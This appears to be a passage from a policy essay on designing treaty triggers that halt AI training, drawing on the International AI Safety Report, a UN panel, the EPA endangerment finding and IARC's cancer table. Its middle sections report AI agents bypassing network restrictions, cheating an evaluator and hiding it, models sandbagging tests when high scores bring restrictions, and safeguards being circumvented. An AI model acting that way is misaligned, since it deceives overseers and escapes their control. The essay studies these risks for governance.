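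The writers treat disagreement in much the same way. The UK Government's notice on the report's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), asks them to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allows them to note dissenting views. On loss of control, they write that "some experts consider such scenarios implausible", while others think them likely enough to merit attention. This description would be accurate whether the experts split 50–50 or 95–5.

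The report does contain some numbers. According to an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past AI safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts. That figure is a measured frequency, and the probabilities in the 2026 edition come from outside forecasters. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record.

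If a treaty's halt trigger depended on that question and its decision threshold were 10%, the AI experts' figure of 20% would mean yes and the superforecasters' figure of 8% would mean no. The International AI Safety Report gives both figures without choosing between them, and it offers no basis for weighting them. A panel that took a weighted average would rule yes unless it gave the superforecasters at least five-sixths of the weight (8 × 5/6 + 20 × 1/6 = 10).

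### A finding on biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose a treaty requires a halt for any model that can give such help.

Some evidence supports a yes ruling. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. In a recent trial, AI systems without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone did on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

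Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small and tested models that are now out of date. Some experts also stress that novices would still have to get equipment and regulated materials, and carry out difficult procedures. Researchers can't easily settle the matter because a realistic experiment might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. They often use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

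A panel would first have to decide what counts as help. A model could help a novice a little, by explaining a textbook chapter, or a great deal, by correcting every failed experiment. The report has no measure of help, but the treaty could set one, such as how many more novices complete a set of substitute tasks when they have the model.

The phrase "could not rule it out" does not give a probability. A developer who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 60% can both truthfully use it. The judgment is also the developers' own, and a later section examines their methods. The International AI Safety Report reports that judgment without endorsing or disputing it.

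The panel would therefore depend on the treaty's default ruling. All of these models would trigger a halt if the default is yes, and none would if it is no.

### A finding on loss of control

The finding on loss of control is much closer to a ruling. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write, without a hedge, that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". A panel could read that as a no for every model then in public use.

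When the International AI Safety Report was written, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. Models also couldn't reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks. Experts disagree about exactly which abilities loss of control would require, but they can still agree that current systems lack them if those systems fall well short on any plausible list.

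The same chapter reports that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much this weakens their conclusion. At a 10% threshold, the ruling is no if they are still 99% sure that the abilities are absent, but yes if they are only 85% sure, because that leaves a 15% chance that the abilities are present.

The International AI Safety Report also points out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. A halt panel would mostly judge such internal systems, and the phrase "current systems" may not cover them.

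Bengio and colleagues warn in the chapter that it is difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before mandatory measures are justified, which is a problem for anyone drafting a halt trigger. They add that even with agreed thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed them, because abilities may combine in ways that nobody yet understands well. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by naming a task that testers can observe, such as a model copying itself to an outside server without help, instead of "loss of control". It would then miss any route to losing control that doesn't involve the task.

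The table sets both findings against what a ruling requires.

| Needed for a ruling | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Defined ability | Help for novices, amount unspecified | Experts disagree about which abilities matter |
| Probability | None | None |
| Date | Models released in 2025 | Evidence up to December 2025 |
| Named model | Several, on their developers' judgment | None, only "current systems" |

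### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in August 2025. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. Bengio is one of its two co-chairs.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members wrote it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. A brief on a single incident followed in September, and the next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

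The preliminary report's executive summary gives no likelihood terms with defined ranges and no confidence levels. The report as a whole represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It finds "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a similar remark by Bengio, that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Both statements matter to a government deciding whether to regulate AI at all, but they don't help a panel identify which model's training should stop, because they apply equally to harmless and dangerous agents.

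At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was doing a politician's job by adding the value judgment that the panel's mandate leaves out. But because the findings carry no probabilities, nobody can tell how likely he thought the harms were, or how unlikely they would have to be for waiting to be acceptable.

The September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is closer to what a halt panel would need, because it covers particular systems over a particular period. It examines how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Between May and July 2026, the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures and on an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests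 AI models. It came out less than two months after the end of July, so scientists can evidently assess a specific case much faster than an annual report allows.

The incident also shows how quickly a general finding can become outdated. In February, Bengio and colleagues listed three conditions for loss of control: sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity to do so. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that over the summer "all three came together in a real system".

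Whether this amounted to loss of control depends on the definition. It did not under the February definition, because people stopped the agents without extreme cost. The UN panel's broader definition covers any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, and might well include agents that got past their restrictions and concealed it. A treaty could have required a halt in July only if it had adopted the UN panel's definition.

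The brief doesn't settle this, and it gives no probability or timing for severe loss of control. The panel says it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That reasoning is sound, but a halt panel that reported the same thing would not have ruled the ability in or out, so the default ruling would apply.

### Waiting for strong evidence

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem that the UN panel also describes. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks emerges. Governments may entrench measures that don't work or do harm if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

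These are the two errors in the threshold formula, a false halt and a missed crossing. The dilemma doesn't show which is worse, so it can't justify a particular decision threshold, such as 10% or 90%. But it does count against a rule that permits a halt only once the evidence is strong, because training continues during the wait.

AI can advance considerably during that delay. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months, and the UN panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months. If testing, review and publication take 14 months, the newest agents will by then complete tasks four times as long at the seven-month rate, and about 11 times as long at the four-month rate. Software tasks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, but a ruling that took 14 months would probably concern a model that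 its developer had already replaced.

Strong evidence may also never come, because the law restricts the most informative weapons experiments and developers keep much of what they know private. Models may score lower when a high score could trigger a halt. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

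A failed test is less reassuring if the model may be hiding the ability. In the previous section's example, a failure lowered the panel's probability that the model has the ability from 50% to just under 5%, because a model with the ability fails only 5% of the time and one without it always fails. Suppose a model with the ability would hide it 40% of the time. Its chance of failing rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 43%, and the panel's probability after a failure should be 0.215/0.715, or 30%. At a 10% threshold, the same test result now leads to a yes instead of a no. Nobody knows the true rate of hiding, and it may be far below 40%, but the panel has to assume one to make a ruling.

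A panel should still sometimes wait for more evidence. For example, if a decisive test will be ready in two weeks and a halt would take a year to lift, the panel should probably run the test first. A treaty could allow this by giving the panel a fixed period to gather evidence, after which the default ruling applies.

### Whether to grade the findings or create a separate body

There is a good case for leaving the International AI Safety Report as it is. It covers subjects as different as cyberattacks, jobs and AI companions, and a single grading scale might not suit them all. Its contributors agree on the core findings, even though they disagree about how severe the risks may become. Governments with very different policies can use it, partly because it doesn't commit them to anything.

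If the International AI Safety Report's wording could stop a training run, governments and companies would have a reason to fight over it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already review drafts, though the writers decide what to do with their comments. Tony Oweke, who has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel is valuable because it is independent, but that its first report left open how it secures that independence.

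Grades would still give readers more information than the present wording does. They would help most with the unqualified statement about loss of control, where readers now have to guess how sure the writers are. They would help less where experts are deeply divided, since the IPCC's rules often yield no probability there. A private poll of the contributors on a few precisely worded questions might be more useful. Publishing the spread of answers would show whether "some experts" means half of them or a handful, without requiring them to agree on a term.

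Even if the report graded its confidence in every finding, it could not rule on a model that finished training after the writers' deadline, or on one they had never been allowed to test. Those rulings require a separate body that has access to unreleased models and answers a single question, using a threshold the treaty has already set. The report could supply that body with background evidence, such as which tests are reliable and how often models hide their capabilities. The writers could then continue to describe disagreements at length, because a halt would no longer depend on their wording.

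A ruling body would be hard to staff. The UN panel describes the institutions for independent assessment of AI as "embryonic" and finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf have all worked on both of the existing bodies, and a ruling body would probably recruit from the same small group. To keep assessment and ruling separate, a treaty would need to bar people from serving on both the assessment and ruling bodies, which might make the seats hard to fill.

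## The US endangerment finding on greenhouse gases

The United States has already tried having one group assess the evidence and another make the ruling. In December 2009, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used findings that the IPCC and American scientific bodies had already graded to rule that greenhouse gases endanger the public. EPA withdrew the ruling in February 2026.

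Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires EPA's Administrator to set emission standards for new vehicles if, in the Administrator's judgment, their emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Welfare includes crops, property, weather and climate. The section works much like a halt trigger, because a positive finding obliges EPA to act. But EPA can fit its standards to the cost and the available technology, whereas a halt trigger leads directly to a halt.

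"May reasonably be anticipated" serves as the decision threshold, and it has no number in it.

### When doubt stops being an excuse

In 1999 the International Center for Technology Assessment and 18 other organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that the Clean Air Act gave it no such power and that using the power would be unwise even if it existed. It based part of its case on scientific uncertainty. A 2001 National Research Council report had said that recent climate changes were likely mostly due to human activity, but also that nobody could establish the causal link unequivocally. EPA gave decisive weight to the second statement.

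A federal appeals court let the refusal stand. According to ELR's *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a digest of the case, the court allowed the Administrator to weigh policy considerations alongside the scientific doubts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in 2007.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that if uncertainty is so profound that EPA cannot make a reasoned judgment, "EPA must say so". The legal question was whether EPA had enough information to make an endangerment finding, and its preference not to regulate because of "some residual uncertainty" was irrelevant.

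EPA could therefore answer yes, answer no, or say that it couldn't tell, and it had to give reasons in each case. The majority also seemed to let EPA put off deciding if it had "some reasonable explanation", but the majority rejected every policy reason EPA had offered, including the existence of voluntary programmes and the effect on negotiations with developing countries. Scalia (2007), in dissent, complained that this left profound uncertainty as the only ground for delay. EPA later read the decision in much the same way.

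Almost every scientific finding leaves some doubt, so an agency allowed to stay silent whenever doubt remains could stay silent forever. Suppose an AI panel worked under the Court's rule and found a dangerous ability "likely", with medium confidence. It couldn't decline to rule just because it was uncertain. It would have to rule, or declare publicly that the evidence was too poor for any reasoned judgment and defend that claim in court, and its own published finding of "likely" would make the claim harder to defend.

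The Court set no deadline, though. In December 2007, according to a timeline from EPA (2021), the agency sent a draft finding to the White House budget office, which never entered it into review by other agencies. EPA issued the final positive finding two years later, a decade after the petition. Until then, it set no greenhouse gas standards for cars, the same result as a negative finding.

The Court also did not hold that doubt must lead to action. It left open whether EPA had to find endangerment, and the agency could still decline to regulate car emissions if it honestly declared the science too uncertain. In a halt trigger, this would be a default ruling of no. A treaty could copy the duty to declare, but add a deadline and make yes the default.

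### From "very likely" to yes

EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009) relies mainly on reports by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. Several commenters wanted a new assessment of climate science, but Administrator Lisa Jackson did not commission one. EPA reasoned that the existing reports drew on thousands of studies and had gone through more review than any journal article. It read other studies largely to see whether they would change the conclusions it drew from these reports, and decided that they didn't.

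The table gives some of the graded statements on which Jackson relied.

| Finding | Likelihood term |
|---|---|
| The rise in greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the global warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely |
| Known natural external causes alone produced the warming of the past half century | Very unlikely |
| The pattern of that warming arose without any external cause | Extremely unlikely |
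| Greenhouse gases from human activity caused more than half of North America's warming from 1951 to 2006 | Likely |
| The world will warm more in the 21st century than in the past century, even if emissions grow slowly | Very likely |
| All of the United States will warm this century | Very likely |

EPA attached the IPCC's percentages to these words only where it was reporting the assessments. It cautions in a footnote that "likely" may not have the same numerical meaning elsewhere in the document. So readers can't assume that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% when EPA writes in its own voice that the threat to public health "will likely mount over time".

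The table covers only the climate, while the Act is about danger to people, and graded terms are much rarer in that part of the finding. Jackson considered each kind of harm separately, judging which way the evidence pointed and how much weight to give it. Models and observations indicated that warming would worsen summer smog in polluted regions, which she counted as strong and clear support for a yes. EPA admitted it wasn't clear whether extra deaths in hot weather would outnumber the deaths avoided in milder winters, but it counted heat as support too, citing a study of 50 American cities in which cold snaps raised death rates by 1.6% and heat waves by 5.7%. The effects on pollen and insect-borne disease were too uncertain to carry much weight. On the welfare side, the risks to water supplies and coasts gave the clearest support, while the possible gains and losses for crops over the next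 few decades looked about equal.

She then judged the harms and benefits together. EPA describes this judgment as "largely qualitative" and says that no precise metric could replace it. She was guided by a sliding scale, on which a severe harm needs less probability than a mild one, and a catastrophic harm needs very little. For hurricanes, EPA wrote that even a low probability of more destructive storms was enough to find coastal communities in danger.

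Jackson also had to find that vehicles contributed to the problem. The vehicles covered by the section produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23% of America's. The section does not require a "significant" contribution, as some other parts of the Act do, and EPA considered either figure sufficient.

EPA did not consider the cost of regulating in its ruling. It compared endangerment to an illness, where whether the patient is ill is a separate question from whether the cure is worse than the disease. For a similar reason, it ignored people's future efforts to adapt. If EPA had counted them, it would have been less likely to identify a problem that society seemed likely to cope with well.

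The threshold formula, F / (F + M), depends on both the loss from a false halt (F) and the loss from a missed crossing (M). Jackson weighed probability against something like M and left F out. That can work under the Clean Air Act because EPA considers costs later, when it writes the standards. A halt trigger has no such later stage, so its drafters have to include F in the threshold.

### The demand for a minimum risk

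Opponents of the finding argued that Congress had required at least a "significant risk of harm". Some of them said that without such a minimum, EPA's approach practically guaranteed a finding of endangerment and left its critics to prove that greenhouse gases were safe.

EPA's answer relied on *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 appeals court decision about lead in petrol. The manufacturer had argued that EPA must show that harm was probable. The court disagreed and held that a "significant" risk was enough when the harm was widespread lead poisoning. But it declined to make "significant" the minimum for every case, holding that the risk needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the harm.

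That is close to what the threshold formula gives for serious harms. When M is much larger than F, F / (F + M) is nearly equal to F / M, which halves each time M doubles. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt, the formula gives a threshold of 10% and F / M gives 11%. If it is 99 times as bad, both give about 1%. The gap is larger for milder harms. When the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives 50%, while F / M gives 100%, which means certainty would be required.

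Congress rewrote the Act in 1977 with the *Ethyl* decision in mind. It wanted to avoid both holding EPA to a nearly impossible standard of proof and making polluters prove their emissions safe.

States and industry groups challenged the 2009 finding in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They objected, among other things, that EPA had not quantified the risk. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A* (2012), the court held that EPA did not need to set a minimum threshold of risk or harm. The agency could find endangerment based on either a smaller risk of greater harm or a greater risk of smaller harm. The court also held that some uncertainty does not by itself invalidate an endangerment finding.

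The challengers also argued that finding endangerment would have absurd results, because once EPA regulated greenhouse gases from cars, other parts of the Act would eventually require permits for hundreds of thousands of small sources. The judges in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* called this irrelevant because the Act required a "scientific judgment" about danger, not a discussion of policy.

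The court was right that the Act contains no minimum, and a single percentage would have been hard to apply to smog, floods and crop failures at once. But "scientific judgment" does not fully describe what Jackson did. She also had to decide how small a chance of a worse hurricane still counts as danger, which no climate model can show. That is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described, and Jackson could make it because Congress had given the job to her office. A panel of AI experts would not have that authority unless a treaty granted it.

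The opponents also had a point that drafters of a halt trigger should take seriously: with a sliding scale that has no numbers, it is unclear what evidence would have led to a no. Congress had to write a single test to cover every pollutant that vehicles might emit. A halt trigger usually concerns one ability, so its negotiators can estimate how bad it would be to halt unnecessarily or to fail to halt when necessary, and set a numerical threshold accordingly.

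### The reversal

IHMM, a hazardous-materials institute, notes that EPA proposed on 29 July 2025 to rescind the finding. At the same time, the Energy Department released a report by five researchers, who argued that warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed and that American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the climate. In September, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded from their own review that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that later evidence had strengthened the case for it.

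EPA had proposed a climate-science argument for rescinding its 2009 endangerment finding, which could have led to a ruling on how much scientific doubt is compatible with finding endangerment. No such ruling followed, because EPA did not adopt that argument in the final action. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states that the agency is "not basing this action on a new finding", although Administrator Lee Zeldin still had concerns about the 2009 analysis.

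| Argument for rescission | What it depends on | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| The section covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure | Reading the statute | Yes |
| Congress must clearly authorise a policy of this importance (the "major questions" doctrine) | Reading the statute | Yes |
| Ending all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would barely change temperature or sea level | Climate modelling, and a legal view that this matters | Yes |
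| The climate science behind the finding was unsound | Science | No |

The rescission is therefore not evidence that the science had weakened. By 2021 the IPCC had dropped its "very likely" and stated as fact that human influence had warmed the climate. EPA concluded that it had no authority under this section to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, which has the same effect on vehicle standards as finding that they do not.

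The legal arguments face an obstacle because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that EPA has authority to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA relies on later decisions by the same court, including one from 2024 that requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's expertise.

For a halt trigger, the modelling argument matters most. In 2009 EPA treated the effectiveness of regulation as irrelevant to whether a danger existed, and the appeals court agreed. In 2026 the agency argued that even eliminating all US vehicle emissions would change temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. This has some merit as a reason for not acting, since M is small if one country's cars make little difference. But if 25 sources each produce 4% of a pollutant, the same argument applies to each one, and the pollutant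 goes unregulated. The Court's majority made a related point in 2007, that agencies usually whittle away at massive problems over time.

An AI developer facing a halt could similarly argue that its rivals would continue anyway. If negotiators leave it to the panel to judge that argument, every developer will raise it at every ruling.

Challengers to the rescission had until 20 April 2026 to petition the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the finding in 2012. *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, predicted a challenge there and said the Supreme Court would probably make the final decision. Courts normally judge an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave, so the litigation is unlikely to settle the scientific dispute. If the courts ultimately reject EPA's reasons, the 2009 finding should return. If they accept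 that the statutory section doesn't cover global climate change, no amount of evidence could lead to a yes ruling under it unless Congress changed the law.

### Would a number have helped?

Leaving the threshold to judgment had advantages. Jackson could apply the test to greenhouse gases even though Congress had last rewritten it in 1977, long before most legislators worried about global warming. The majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* thought Congress had chosen broad language to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. AI changes much faster than air pollution, and a treaty that listed only today's dangerous abilities could be out of date within a year or two. Relying on judgment, Jackson could also use evidence that nobody had converted into a probability, which was most of the evidence on harm.

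The drawback was that the answer depended heavily on who was in office. Under the same sentence of the law, EPA refused to regulate in 2003, found endangerment in 2009 and said in 2026 that the question was not its to decide, and each position suited the president at the time.

A numerical threshold would have made EPA's 2003 refusal harder to defend. Suppose the Act had required EPA to report the probability of danger and to answer yes if it was above 50%. EPA could not have defended its refusal only by citing the lack of an unequivocal causal link, because a link can be uncertain and still be more likely than not. It would have had to give a figure, which other scientists could have disputed.

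The same number would have made no difference in 2026, because EPA disputed what the law covered, not how probable the danger was. A government that wants to escape a halt could likewise accept that a model has the forbidden ability but argue that the treaty doesn't apply, because the model is a modified copy of an older one or because the army trained it. Negotiators should spend at least as long deciding what counts as a model and whose training runs the treaty covers as they spend choosing between 10% and 20%.

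## IARC's table for turning graded evidence into cancer categories

In 2009 EPA's Administrator had to weigh smog, heat deaths and crop yields against one another without a rule for combining them. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), has such a rule for the narrower question of whether something can cause cancer in people. Since 1971 it has evaluated more than 1,000 "agents", its term for the chemicals, infections, foods, occupations such as painting, and other things it assesses. For each agent, a working group of outside scientists grades the evidence and then finds the matching category in a published table.

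The table appears in IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for these evaluations. IARC (2026) was still directing readers to that edition in July.

### How the table works

A working group grades three streams of evidence separately.

Evidence of cancer in humans is "sufficient" if studies link the agent to cancer and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". Confounding means that something else, such as smoking, produced the link. The evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the group can't rule out chance, bias or confounding, and "inadequate" if the studies are missing, poor or contradictory.

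Animal evidence gets the same grades, but the criteria are more mechanical. A grade of "sufficient" normally requires an increase in tumours in two species, in two independent studies of one species, or in both sexes of one species in a single well-conducted study.

Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent acts on the body, for example by damaging genes or suppressing the immune system. The group grades it as strong, limited or inadequate. If it is strong, the group also records whether it comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from experimental systems such as rodents.

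| Humans | Animals | Mechanisms | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
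| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, limited, or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
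| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal tumours arise in a way that doesn't happen in humans | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | The same | Group 3, not classifiable |
| Any other combination | | | Group 3 |

Below Group 1, IARC classifies an agent mostly by counting how many of three findings apply to it: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. An agent with two findings goes into Group 2A if at least one of them involves people or human cells, and an agent with one finding goes into Group 2B.

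Before 2019, working groups usually combined the human and animal evidence first, then used mechanistic evidence to raise or lower the result. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended considering all three together, partly because newer chemicals may have many mechanistic studies but few human or animal studies.

### PFOA, aspartame and red meat

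The table below gives the grades for five agents.

| Agent | Humans | Animals | Mechanisms | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA (2023) | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| PFOS (2023) | Inadequate | Limited | Strong, in exposed people | Group 2B |
| Aspartame (2023) | Limited | Limited | Limited | Group 2B |
| Red meat (2015) | Limited | Inadequate | Strong | Group 2A |
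| Processed meat (2015) | Sufficient | Inadequate | Moderate (a grade since dropped) | Group 1 |

PFOA is a long-lasting chemical that manufacturers have used in stain-resistant and waterproof coatings. When IARC put it in Group 2B in 2014, the evidence that it causes cancer in humans was graded limited. Zahm, Bonde and colleagues (2023), in *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid*, report that the human evidence, on kidney and testicular cancer, was still limited. But a newer study had found tumours in both male and female rats, and studies of exposed people had found weaker responses to vaccines and changes in how genes are regulated. That combination matches the second row of IARC's table, so PFOA moved up two categories, to Group 1.

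PFOS, a related chemical, had the same mechanistic grade. However, its main animal study met the standard in only one sex of rat, so the animal evidence counted as limited and PFOS went into Group 2B. If the tumours had appeared in both sexes, the table would have indicated Group 1, skipping 2A. Fixed rules often produce jumps like this, and a halt rule based on such a table would too.

The sweetener aspartame had limited evidence in every stream. Three studies linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer, but the working group couldn't rule out chance, bias or confounding. The limited human evidence alone was enough to put aspartame in Group 2B, and the limited animal and mechanistic evidence didn't change the category. At the same meeting, the working group put the flavouring compound methyleugenol in Group 2A. Nobody had studied whether it causes cancer in people, but its animal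 evidence was sufficient and its mechanistic evidence was strong.

Ignoring weak evidence can be a mistake. Suppose a panel starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each of three independent pieces of evidence triples the odds. One piece raises the probability to 25% (3 to 9), and all three raise it to 75% (27 to 9). A table that counts only strong findings would treat these two cases alike. This can be defended on the grounds that weak studies often share flaws, so three of them may provide little more evidence than one.

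IARC classified red meat before it adopted the current table, but the table's fifth row gives the same category. Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues (2015) report in *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat* that seven of 14 cohort studies, which follow people over time, linked high consumption of red meat to colorectal cancer. Several good studies found no clear link, and the effects of diet are hard to separate from those of lifestyle, so IARC rated the human evidence as limited. Strong mechanistic evidence raised the category to 2A, even though adequate animal evidence was lacking.

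For processed meat, 12 of 18 cohort studies found a link to cancer, and a majority of the working group considered the human evidence sufficient. That judgment put processed meat in Group 1, because sufficient human evidence leads to Group 1 whatever the other grades are.

### Strength of evidence and size of risk

IARC's categories grade the evidence that an agent can cause cancer (hazard), not the probability that a given exposure will cause it (risk). A powerful carcinogen that few people have studied may therefore be in Group 2B, while a weak one with sufficient evidence belongs in Group 1.

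Processed meat is in a higher category than red meat because the working group was surer that its link to cancer was causal. Bouvard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the risk of colorectal cancer rose by 17% for every 100 grams of red meat eaten per day and by 18% for every 50 grams of processed meat. Processed meat therefore looks about twice as harmful per gram, but that isn't why it was put in the higher category.

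IARC and an expert committee on food additives assessed aspartame's hazard and risk separately. Their joint announcement, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), reported IARC's Group 2B classification and the committee's decision to keep the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is 2.8 grams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. The two results are compatible because evidence that a substance might cause cancer at some dose doesn't show that ordinary doses are dangerous.

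The terms "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic only mark stronger and weaker evidence. IARC says they have "no quantitative significance", so the categories aren't likelihood terms either. Knowing that people misread the words, IARC's advisers looked for replacements, but found that the alternatives could mislead in other ways and might be hard to translate.

A treaty could also do without probabilities, by requiring a halt whenever the evidence reaches the equivalent of Group 2A. The panel could then rule even when nobody could justify a specific probability. But negotiators who wanted a 10% threshold could not tell whether it corresponds to 2A, 2B or neither.

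The size of the effect also needs separate treatment. If there is conclusive evidence that a model helps novices make a biological weapon, a table like IARC's would put the model in the top category even if the help is slight, unless the capability threshold specifies how much help is needed to meet it.

### A scheme without a "no"

IARC used to have a Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". An IARC list from before 2019 covers 998 agents, with 505 in Group 3 and only one in Group 4. Smith and Perfetti (2019), in *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately*, identify the Group 4 agent as caprolactam, an ingredient of nylon.

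The 2019 revision merged Group 4 into Group 3. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) explain in *The IARC Monographs* that IARC reviews only agents that people are exposed to and that are already suspected of causing cancer, so there is nearly always some evidence of a hazard. A definite "no" would also require studies covering every susceptible population, kind of exposure and type of cancer, which they call "nearly impossible to attain".

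A working group can still write that an agent is well studied and shows no sign of causing cancer. But the category remains "not classifiable", which IARC says is not a finding of safety. According to ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026), 498 of about 1,060 agents are now in Group 3. Smith and Perfetti estimated from a random sample that roughly a quarter of the group's chemicals belonged in Group 4. If they are right, more than 100 agents that should have received a "no" are in the same group as agents that nobody has studied properly.

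The table also discards most negative evidence. Working groups can grade human or animal studies as "suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", but for animals the table groups that grade with "limited" and "inadequate" as "less than sufficient". A chemical that passed excellent tests in two species therefore gets the same result as one that nobody has tested on animals. Negative evidence can lower a category only by showing that a mechanism behind animal tumours doesn't operate in humans.

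IARC can tolerate this because it makes no policy recommendations and leaves governments to decide what to do about Group 3. A halt panel has to rule yes or no, because training either continues or stops. If its table had no category for "no", a default ruling of yes would mean that a developer could never clear a model, however good the tests, while a default of no would let an untested model continue training just like a thoroughly tested one.

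An AI panel should be able to reach a "no" somewhat more easily than IARC, since it judges one model against one described ability instead of a chemical's effects on everybody over a lifetime. It could adapt IARC's definition of evidence suggesting a lack of carcinogenicity, which requires several good studies that agree, cover the full range of human exposure and rule out all but a very small effect. For a model, that might mean that several teams tried to draw out the ability with the best tools available and all failed. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail 60 independent attempts in a row only about 5% of the time, so 60 failures are fairly good evidence that a model's success rate is below 5%. They are much weaker evidence if every attempt used the same poor method, or if the model was hiding the ability.

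### What an AI panel could borrow

The table is useful mainly because IARC wrote it before anyone knew the grades for PFOA or aspartame. When human and animal evidence conflict, the working group doesn't have to invent a way of combining them, and outsiders can check that it followed the table.

Experts still have to use judgment when they grade the evidence. Anyone can check whether tumours appeared in both sexes of rat, but there is no similar check for whether a group ruled out confounding with "reasonable confidence". A formula would not obviously give different grades to red meat, with seven of 14 studies, and processed meat, with 12 of 18. IARC's advisers rejected checklists and formulas for grading human studies because each study has its own weaknesses and experts need room to weigh them.

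A single grade can also decide the category. A minority of the aspartame working group considered the animal evidence sufficient, which would have put aspartame in Group 2A. Because the table is public, everyone grading a stream of evidence knows what each grade would lead to. IARC has subgroups propose the grades, but the full working group can revise them before it settles on a category. A treaty could go further and have separate teams fix their grades before seeing one another's.

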